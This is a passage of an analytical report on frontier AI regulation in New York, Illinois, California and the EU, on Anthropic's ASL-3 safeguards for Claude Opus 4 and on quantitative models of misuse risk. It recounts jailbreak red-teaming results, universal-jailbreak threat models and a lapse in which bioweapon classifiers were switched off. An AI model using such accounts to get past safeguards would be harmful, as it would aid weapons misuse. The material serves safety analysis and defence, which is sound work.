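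Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments replaced the whole article, removing the duty to implement appropriate safeguards and the ban on dangerous releases. They also removed state officials' right to see unredacted protocols on request, which the *Guide to the RAISE Act* lists among the original provisions. The maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry.

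The amending bill's text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, links assessments to safeguards in nearly the same way as California's SB 53 and uses the same phrase, "based on the results of assessments". A large developer must also comply with its framework and publish the same four summaries at each release. A company that had written a framework and system card for SB 53 could probably use them in New York with few changes. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

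New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while SB 53 requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" them. California legislators cut a similar phrase, "specific detail", from their bill. New York's attorney general might argue that a promise of "appropriate safeguards" is not detailed enough, but no court has considered the question.

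New York's Act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements. The office could perhaps require developers to say which test result led to which safeguard. Neither state's statute requires this now. The Act does not expressly allow the office to prescribe the safeguards themselves.

### Illinois adds an auditor

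Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The House had passed it 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) finds the three state laws very similar in scope and substance except for the audits. Like the others, the Illinois law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and mitigating risk, and to summarise their assessments when they release a model. The Act takes effect at the start of 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

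From then on, a developer with over $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the Act also sets requirements for auditors' competence and independence. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and it sends both to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, according to a leaflet from the software vendor Carahsoft.

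An auditor with access to the company's records could check facts that a reader of a system card can't, such as whether Heron's classifiers were running on the day of release and whether the red team tested the model that the company sold. But the audits confirm compliance with the companies' own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. The auditor could report that Heron's developer had skipped its classifiers, but would have no obvious basis for objecting that the 25-point threshold was too high or that the framework should have called for stronger safeguards.

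Akerman, a law firm, loosely compares SB 315 to securities law, which makes companies disclose risks and lets investors judge them. This approach is more limited for AI models because investors can sell their shares if a disclosure alarms them, but people endangered by a biological attack may never have used the model and can't protect themselves by choosing another.

The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) raises the practical objection that nobody yet has the infrastructure to audit these companies credibly. This is a reason to build that infrastructure before 2028, and California's new register of AI auditors may help. The first reports should also be read cautiously, since an inexperienced auditor may check that documents exist without being able to tell whether a safeguard works.

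*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) argues that the three states designed their laws as a set. President Trump has issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York and California laws as prime targets. If the challenges succeeded, American developers would still have to comply with the AI Act for any model they offered in Europe.

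### One framework for California and Europe

A company subject to several of these regimes can try to satisfy them with one document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, serves as both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

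The treatment of cyber offence shows how far an outsider can follow OpenAI from a test result to a safeguard. The company defines the risk in almost the same words as the Code: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by making them much easier for malicious actors. This is broader than SB 53's definition, which covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's three tiers therefore include help to human hackers:

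| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Give help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with known methods of attack |
| 2 | Substantially help a small organisation attack at scale, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities |
| 3 | Find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction |

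To place a model in a tier, OpenAI first runs evaluations with performance levels set in advance. A low score can help rule out a tier, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it, so the company also considers expert red-teaming, consultations and more expensive third-party tests before making what it calls a holistic judgement. It treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, and says it has treated models as having reached a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. This approach fits the Code's safety margin well, but the document doesn't give the performance levels, so a reader who saw a model's scores couldn't work out its tier.

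According to the document, when OpenAI decides that a model has reached Tier 2, it implements "appropriate safety mitigations" tailored to the model's capability and deployment. It won't deploy the model unless the residual risk is acceptable or further mitigations make it so. OpenAI lists classifiers, automated detection and human review among its monitoring tools, and it protects unreleased weights with encryption, access controls and approval by more than one person. It doesn't tie any of these measures to a tier, so a reader can't tell what would change between Tier 1 and Tier 2. OpenAI also doesn't state how much residual risk it would accept.

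Measure 1.1 of the Code requires a description of the mitigations for each tier. OpenAI may have included one in the full framework it gives the AI Office, since the Code allows it to publish only a summary. The published document also has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can address better by monitoring after release than by testing beforehand. Measure 4.1 requires tiers for that risk, so the full version would need to include them too.

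In California, this document is OpenAI's SB 53 framework, and it is probably specific enough to satisfy the law. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking that framework, so a more specific promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may be harder to enforce than one made here.

The document also gives OpenAI discretion over who checks the decision. OpenAI "may" seek the views of outside experts, and its internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on whether the risks are acceptable. For the EU, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk. From 2028, Illinois will require an outside party to check whether the company kept its commitments, but the company still sets those commitments itself under all four regimes.

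| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | The company, which must make it measurable and justify it to the AI Office | The company | The company | The company |
| Is a safeguard required? | Yes, wherever the risk would otherwise be unacceptable by the company's own criteria | Only if the company's framework promises it | Only if the company's framework promises it | Only if the company's framework promises it |
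| Who sees the reasoning? | The AI Office sees the full justification; the public may get a summary of results and safeguards | The public sees the framework and summaries of results; the company need not give reasons for release | As in California, but the state office may add reporting duties | As in California, plus an audit summary and a redacted audit report |
| Who checks? | The AI Office, and usually independent evaluators | The Attorney General, with no compulsory audit | The Department of Financial Services and the Attorney General, with no compulsory audit | An independent auditor every year from 2028, and the Attorney General |

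## Claude Opus 4 in May 2025: safeguards added because a risk could not be ruled out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. No law required this, because SB 53 came later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, governed the release.

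### The rule in force

The policy has two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches CBRN-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It reaches CBRN-4 if it can substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

Anthropic attaches a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL) Standard, to each threshold. Every earlier Claude model had run under ASL-2, which includes refusal training and defences against opportunistic attempts to steal the model's weights. CBRN-3 requires ASL-3. The ASL-3 deployment standard requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability, and the security standard requires strong protection of the weights against most attackers. Anthropic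 expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4, but hadn't yet specified what ASL-4 would contain.

To keep a model at ASL-2, Anthropic has to show that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Staff must map the likely threats, test a version of the model without refusal training, give it the tools a realistic attacker would have, and forecast how much it might improve before the next round of tests. If they can't make the case, Anthropic must treat the model as though it had passed the threshold, apply ASL-3, and confirm that the model doesn't need ASL-4. A footnote allows for a long period in which Anthropic can neither show that models are close to the threshold nor rule it out.

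The threshold is loosely defined, and Anthropic says in the policy that it is uncertain how to choose a specific one. It keeps a confidential list of the capabilities that would worry it. Its 2023 baseline assumes an attacker with funding and up to a year to work, and Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that comparing against this baseline is hard in practice.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the decision. One internal team reports on the model's capabilities and a second criticises the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, receive the results.

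### What the tests found

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released with it. The most direct test was an uplift trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

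The internet group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group scored 63%, both give or take 13 points, a ratio of 2.53. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that threshold to rule out the need for ASL-3.

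The groups were even smaller than Heron's, and the margins of error are wide. At the extremes of both groups' margins, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or higher than 6. The upper line of 5 was also too high for this trial. If the internet group scores 25%, a perfect plan scores only four times as much, so no model could have reached the line. Anthropic gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, no model could have reached it either. The trial could have helped to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, but it had little chance of showing that one had.

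The other tests pointed in different directions:

| Test for ASL-3 | Line that Anthropic set | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Acceptable at 2.8 times or less; significant added risk at 5 times or more | 2.53 times |
| Three days of questioning by Deloitte biosecurity staff | No number; a written judgement | Substantially more risk in parts of the process, but critical errors that would stop many attackers |
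| Two long virology tasks that the model does by itself | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 83% on one, 72% on the other |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the line, like the previous model |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on at least 27 | Better on 17 |
| Designing DNA that would assemble into a virus and pass synthesis companies' checks | Success at both for at least one pathogen | Never both at once |
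| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

On one of the virology tasks, Opus 4 scored above the threshold for ruling in the risk. It did slightly worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on the weapons questions, although Anthropic considers the grading of that test unreliable. The image questions were no longer useful for distinguishing safe models from dangerous ones, because Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2, had already outscored the experts.

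Even consistent scores on written plans would not have shown whether someone could carry them out. Anthropic calls text-based trials substantially weaker proxies for the real task, which also takes materials, persistence and practical skill. The experts it surveyed disagreed about how much of a barrier the practical skill is. The evidence was also almost entirely about biology. Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations of its own and relied on government institutes for analysis. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested for nuclear and radiological risks but did not publish its results.

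Anthropic was more confident that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 safeguards. The model did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on questions about unusual biological engineering, and scored clearly below the threshold on four of six computational biology tasks. Questioning by an outside specialist suggested that the model was unlikely to give experts much help in developing new weapons.

Despite its faults, the uplift trial was more than other companies had published. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven developers, lists one such trial for Anthropic and none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI.

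### Deciding before the results were in

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 that its next most advanced model would get the stronger protections even if it hadn't yet found them necessary. Sonnet 3.7 had shown some improvement on biological weapons tasks, and Anthropic expected a coming model to reach the threshold soon. It wanted to have the safeguards ready by then and to get practice running them.

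Anthropic began moving to ASL-3 as a precaution before it had the results for Opus 4. Those results then ruled out going back to ASL-2, at least for the time being. *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic's announcement of the decision, presents the caution as something the company's policy allows, but the policy required it once staff could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic called the step provisional and said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that the model hadn't crossed it.

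### What each safeguard was for

Anthropic built the deployment safeguards around one kind of attacker, a non-expert who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. To get that much help, this attacker would need a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats the safeguards on most questions in a field and still leaves the answers good enough to use.

The main defence is a set of classifiers, language models that block only a narrow range of harmful information in real time. To train them, Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited, borderline and clearly harmless uses, then had a model generate examples of each. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Opus 4 still relied on older measures, such as refusal training, against chemical, radiological and nuclear misuse.

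Some jailbreaks will get past the live classifiers, so Anthropic uses other safeguards to find them. Slower, more powerful classifiers search past conversations, which they can do more effectively because no user is waiting for an answer. A bug bounty pays outside researchers between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. Contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials. When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it generates many variations and trains the classifiers to block them, which it says it can often do within ten days.

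Anthropic exempts some customers from the classifiers after checking their legitimacy, security and record of following its rules, and it continues to monitor them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) judges it unlikely that an attacker would gain access through such an exemption.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a later lapse. In a 2026 report, Anthropic found that roughly 50,000 contractors had used its models with the classifiers' biological blocking switched off. The setting also switched off the logging of flagged conversations, so nobody reviewed them at the time. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, many of them too loosely to stop a malicious applicant.

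Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. Employees who want access to the weights must use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically. Staff computers run only approved software. The most unusual control, which was still preliminary in May 2025, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights take up so much data that a low enough limit should give Anthropic time to notice a theft in progress.

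### What was left out

The deployment safeguards don't aim to stop someone from extracting a single, commonly available fact, such as the formula for sarin, or to block jailbreaks that work on only a few questions. Anthropic also offers less assurance against an attacker who could get what they need from a short conversation, or who chooses a weapon the company didn't focus on. It thinks both cases are less likely, but says it is uncertain.

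The security standard doesn't cover attacks by states that specifically target Anthropic, or by about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic reasons that a CBRN-3 model wouldn't add much to what such attackers can already do. That may be true of their own weapons programmes, but this reasoning doesn't address the possibility that they would pass the weights to someone less capable.

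Version 2.2 also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, which includes any employee who has, or can request, temporary or standing access to systems that process the weights. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the threats behind CBRN-3 don't warrant protection against this wider group. The timing still looks bad, because the company relaxed its security standard in the same month it first had to meet it.

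### The case that the safeguards were enough

The policy doesn't define "robust", so Anthropic had to interpret its own standard before claiming to meet it. It took the standard to require identifying the most likely routes from AI assistance to a CBRN weapon and placing significant obstacles along them. It rejected a stricter reading that would cover every route or demand safeguards that never fail, arguing that the burden would be disproportionate. The company set no numerical limit on the remaining risk because it thought nobody could yet estimate that risk with confidence.

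Much of the evidence about jailbreaks came from earlier classifiers. In a public challenge, red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and at least 33 each. On seven of the eight questions, the successful answers were less detailed than those from a model without safeguards, partly because people moved on to the next question as soon as they had passed one.

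Opus 4 used smaller classifiers, which Anthropic had tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so the company warns that they may be easier to defeat. In tests, near-final versions blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 attempts that applied known attacks to 25 harmful biology questions. This is good evidence about known attacks but much weaker evidence about new ones, so the argument also depends on fixing weaknesses quickly. In one experiment, training the classifiers on variations of older attacks cut the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53%, but the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

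Anthropic also ran an uplift trial on the safeguarded system. Twenty-four people with science backgrounds but no biology experience wrote plans for acquiring a virus, in three groups of eight. One group had internet search, another had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model and a working jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even with an extra day to make up for technical problems, while the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. With groups this small, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the jailbreak gave no help, and the trial covered only one jailbreak. It is still useful because it tests whether an attacker who gets past the safeguards gains anything from doing so.

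In the report's only estimate of how often the defences will fail, Anthropic expects effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to exist on no more than one day in every five to ten. At one day in five, an attacker working for two months would have about twelve days of access. That might be enough for someone who saved his questions for those days, although the company argues that the jailbreak would probably make the answers worse. The estimate is a judgement, and the report doesn't derive it from the test results.

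Outsiders can follow most of this argument but can't check the claim it starts from, that attackers need weeks of help. That claim comes from unpublished work on mapping the threats. A convincing map is the first of the deployment standard's seven criteria, but the report says only that the details are internal. The public version also leaves out proprietary information, preliminary analyses, anything that might help an attacker, and the documentation of how the safeguards work when other companies host the model. Some details should stay private, since publishing a detailed account of how to build a biological weapon would be reckless. Still, if the claim about weeks of help is wrong, a defence designed around universal jailbreaks protects against the wrong threat.

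In a roadmap update on 19 October 2026, Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with the human researchers in the bug bounties it had run from April to September. The comparison used eight questions and three generations of the biological classifiers. The system beat the best human attack in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. The system should help Anthropic find weaknesses before attackers do, but its speed undermines part of the 2025 argument, which assumed that effective attacks would take a skilled person a great deal of time. The update doesn't report how much harmful information either side obtained, so it doesn't show whether the classifiers have become harder to defeat.

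### A vague threshold and the benefit of the doubt

If a threshold is worded only as "significantly", a company can report almost any result as "below" it. Anthropic could easily have done this with Opus 4, because the model's uplift ratio was below the limit the company had called acceptable. A reader who saw only that ratio would have had no grounds to object if Anthropic had released the model under ASL-2.

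Defenders of the policy can answer that it doesn't need a precise threshold, because it requires the stronger safeguards whenever the company can't show that a model is safely below it. A vague threshold therefore leads to more protection. The two possible mistakes also differ in severity, as they did for Heron. Needless safeguards meant some refusals and extra computing power, while a mistaken release under ASL-2 could have given a novice with a widely known jailbreak months of help with a weapon.

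I think the reply is right about how the rule should work, but it depends on who applies it. "Sufficiently far below" is as vague as "significantly", and the company judges both.

Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks, between the cutoffs for ruling the danger out and ruling it in, where Anthropic's method calls for further evaluation. Its uplift ratio of 1.70 was reassuring, but came from an earlier and probably weaker version of the model. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold and released it under ASL-2. That conclusion may well have been correct, but a stricter reader of the same policy could have decided that the risk had not been ruled out.

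Caution was also relatively easy, because Anthropic had spent months preparing the safeguards. The rule would have faced a harder test if the company had been unable to rule out CBRN-4, for which it had no finished standard.

Later evidence suggests that Opus 4's generation of models gave novices less practical help than the written plans implied. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Some could use language models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of those with models and 7% of those without completed the core series of tasks, a difference that was not significant. The researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.6.

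This trial is better evidence than a graded plan because the participants had to make the experiments work, but it wouldn't have settled the question for Anthropic. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real difference, and a 2.6-fold improvement might well count as significant help. The trial also can't show how much the more capable models of late 2026 would help the same novices. In February 2026, Anthropic released a rewritten third version of the policy itself (Anthropic, 2026).

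## Calculating how strong a safeguard must be

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without a numerical limit on the risk left after safeguards. The same month, researchers from several organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute, published a way to estimate that kind of risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could use red-team results to estimate expected harm per year, and withhold a model if the estimate is too high. Under this approach, the size of the risk determines how strong the safeguards must be.

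### The basic sum

Suppose an unprotected model would add 30 units of expected harm a year and the developer accepts 3. (A unit could be a death or a million dollars of damage.) The safeguards must remove 27 of the 30 units, or 90%:

required reduction = 1 − (accepted harm ÷ harm added without safeguards)

If the safeguards remove only 80% of the harm, 6 units remain, which is twice the limit. The developer must then improve the safeguards or narrow access to the model until no more than 3 units remain.

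Now suppose the next model would add 60 units. The requirement rises to 95%, which sounds like a small step up from 90%. But the share of harm that may get through falls from 10% to 5%, so the safeguards have to be twice as good. With a limit of 3 units, the requirement changes like this:

| Harm added without safeguards | Share the safeguards must remove | Share that may get through |
|---|---|---|
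| 15 units | 80% | 20% |
| 30 units | 90% | 10% |
| 60 units | 95% | 5% |
| 300 units | 99% | 1% |

The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to determine how much harm the model would add without safeguards and how much of that harm the safeguards would prevent.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues model a novice acting alone, with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count an effort as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. In their model, safeguards reduce harm by making an attack take longer, which leads more people to give up.

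The developer starts by measuring how long it takes to get harmful help from the model despite its safeguards. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a novice would need, and keep it from the team building the safeguards. Red-teamers then try to get the protected model to answer the requests. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer) and plots each red-teamer's progress against the hours spent.

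Some safeguards, such as account bans, need a separate test. If the system kept banning red-teamers' accounts during the main test, they would spend less time looking for weaknesses. Instead, they only receive a notice when they would have been banned, and time is added to their score. A second red team works out how much time a ban should add.

The estimate will be too low if the red team is worse at this than real novices or doesn't try hard enough. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend hiring skilled contractors, paying them bonuses for success, and excluding the developer's shareholders, who gain from a launch.

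The results go into what the researchers call an uplift model, which has these inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts a year | Experts' estimates |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Experts' estimates |
| f(t) | How the time that novices will invest is distributed | Experts' estimates |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the AI model | Experts' estimates |
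| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with the unprotected model | Experts, using capability evaluations |
| Q | Requests a novice makes per day with the unprotected model | Experts, using capability evaluations |
| E(r) | Time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards | The red team |

Expected harm per year is the number of attempts, times the damage from each success, times the average chance of success across novices with different amounts of patience:

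R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R once with p_none and once with p_post, the chance of success with the protected model. The difference is the harm the model adds. (The paper prints p_pre in the formula for the world without the model, apparently by mistake.) To get p_post, the developer shifts the unprotected curve to the right:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

A novice who has had r requests answered has made as much progress as he would have with the unprotected model, but it has taken him E(r) longer.

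Some invented numbers for Heron show how this produces the 30 units. Ten novices a year attempt an attack, and each successful attack does 100 units of harm. A novice has a 10% chance of success if they finish the preparation and no chance if they give up earlier.

| Situation | Days of preparation | Novices who last that long | Expected harm a year | Added by Heron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Heron | 120 | 10% | 10 | – |
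| Heron without safeguards | 30 | 40% | 40 | 30 |
| Safeguards that cost 45 days | 75 | 16% | 16 | 6 |
| Safeguards that cost 60 days | 90 | 13% | 13 | 3 |

To remove 90% of the harm, the developer needs safeguards that take a novice sixty days to get past, and a red team can test whether they do.

Heron's red team got two answers in 60 hours. If an attack needs 16 answers and each takes 30 hours, the total is 480 hours, or 60 eight-hour days, which is just enough. But this assumes the later answers are as hard to get as the first two. If they are much easier, the attack would take far less than 60 days. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this extrapolation is difficult, so they recommend continuous testing.

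### Keeping the estimate up to date

After a model launches, many more people can attack its safeguards and share what they find. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe therefore follows three policies. It releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the limit. It keeps testing after release and lets the red team use anything a novice could find online. If it estimates that the risk will exceed the limit, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

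To check whether responding within a month is fast enough, the researchers simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the protected model as dangerous as the unprotected one. The risk rises gradually because novices still need time to complete their attempts. In the researchers' example, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, so a developer that responded within one month would be in time.

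The researchers call the one-month deadline arbitrary, and the three months depend on the example's settings, so neither number is a finding about the real world. They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak becomes widely known. A month would be far too slow for an attack that needs only a few days of help, a problem the paper leaves to future work.

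### Matching each danger signal to a safeguard target

Three months earlier, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, had proposed a more general version of the same idea in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Under their proposal, a developer first states its risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity over a period of time, and then translates it into pairs of measurements. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator is a measurable sign that the safeguards work, such as the number of successful jailbreaks per month. When a model reaches a set level on the risk indicator, its safeguards must reach a set level on the control indicator.

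In the paper's fictional example, a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The developer must then meet "security level 3", a grade of protection against theft, to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

Any two of the three quantities determine the third. If the tolerance is 3 units of harm and a model adds 30, safeguards must remove 90% of the harm. If the best available safeguards remove 80%, the same tolerance limits the developer to a model that adds 15 units. Campos and colleagues think the available safeguards are usually the limiting factor, because few exist against the gravest risks. They want a developer that can't reach the required control level to stop development until it can. Clymer and colleagues' policies only restrict release and access.

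A control indicator specifies what the safeguards must achieve. In Heron's framework, the developer promises to use classifiers if uplift exceeds 25 points, but it could keep that promise with classifiers that barely worked. Under the paired method, the developer would promise that once it couldn't rule out 25 points of uplift, getting past the safeguards would take at least sixty days.

The developer can also do most of this work before it trains the model. If it expects its next model to add 60 units, it knows that it will need safeguards that remove 95%, and it can start building them before it has a launch date to meet.

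The link between the two indicators comes from a model of how the harm would happen. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe how to build one in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They break an attack into steps and ask experts how likely each step is to succeed, first without AI and then with an AI model that can solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. The experts give ranges, see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. A computer simulation then samples repeatedly from these ranges to estimate the distribution of possible yearly harm.

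This can take experts up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario. The researchers also tried using language models in place of experts, and the models' answers closely matched those of one of two human groups. The result is mixed, since it suggests that the humans' answers depended partly on who was in the group.

### When the inputs are wrong

Small changes to the inputs can reverse the decision about Heron. If 20% of novices would persist for ninety days instead of 13%, the same safeguards would leave 10 units of added harm, more than three times the limit. Nobody can survey would-be attackers about how long they would persist, so that percentage has to come from expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A developer can choose pessimistic values to be safe, but the researchers warn that overdoing this will "cry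 wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

The uplift model also assumes that an AI model affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. The researchers admit that some of their assumptions are false, and this one looks doubtful. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that AI increased the risk in seven. The increase came from all four factors they considered: more attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success and more damage per attack. If Heron's existence led two more novices a year to attempt an attack, the protected version would add 5.6 units, even though its safeguards were no weaker.

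If evaluators underestimate what the model can do, every estimate that relies on their tests will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this to matter more than any other source of error.

A developer can exploit this uncertainty. With safeguards that remove 80% of the harm, Heron's developer is over its limit. But if the developer finds experts who estimate the unprotected harm at 15 units instead of 30, the requirement falls to 80% and Heron passes. An outsider would struggle to prove that 15 was wrong. The developer should therefore commit to its inputs before it sees the red team's results, and have people with no stake in the launch review those inputs. Campos and colleagues do ask for independent vetting of the test procedures.

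### Rare events and determined attackers

Expected harm is an average, so it can hide the worst outcomes. An expected harm of three units a year could mean losing three units every year or having a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing 3,000. Most people would consider the second much worse if the units were deaths. Campos and colleagues keep such cases distinct in their example by stating the size of the damage and its probability separately.

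Extreme cases are even harder to estimate. Murray and colleagues say that their method probably underestimates total risk where a few events cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling those events separately. The lack of biological attacks in recent years suggests that the risk has been low, but is little help in estimating how fast a new model could raise it.

Delay also works best against attackers who give up easily. With the stronger safeguards, Heron's remaining 3 units come entirely from novices who would persist for 90 days but not 120. Longer delays would deter some of them too. But a well-funded group might assign more people to the job, and Clymer and colleagues' argument covers only novices.

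Their argument also depends on the safeguards staying in place. They support this with a judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. A thief who stole the model's weights could remove the safeguards, so a developer would need a separate argument about security. Campos and colleagues' method can accommodate this argument because it sets a separate control target for protecting the model against theft.

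### A 2026 attempt with real models

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies the expected-harm approach to cyberattacks. It multiplies the number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage per success, subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI, and adjusts the result for who can use the model. On its central assumptions, giving the public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. To bring that below $1 billion, access limits and other safeguards would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access, which corresponds to removing 98.5% of the harm in the calculation at the start of this section.

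The researchers chose most of the inputs themselves and describe them as illustrative. The main outside figure is an estimate that cybercrime does $500 billion of damage a year without AI, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The results rise and fall in proportion to it:

| Yearly cybercrime damage without AI | Harm added under public access | Exposure that keeps harm to $1 billion |
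|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.7% |

Public access fails by a wide margin in every row, and Anterola and colleagues make strong claims only about that result. Whether access for vetted customers would be safe enough depends on how well the vetting and monitoring work, but they had no measurements of either. Of the release options they considered, only keeping the model inside the company clearly met the limit.

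The harm figure also leaves out any help that AI gives defenders. About 73% of the harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where the researchers think defensive AI is most advanced. Even if defenders stopped all of these crimes, $18.25 billion in harm would remain. The $1 billion limit is based loosely on SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, while the harm figure adds up many small incidents over a year.

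Because the dollar figures are so uncertain, the researchers propose using a test result instead to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The trigger is completing a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten, while no model released before 2026 had succeeded. To avoid relying on one lucky run, the researchers require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets that condition, however many attempts fail.

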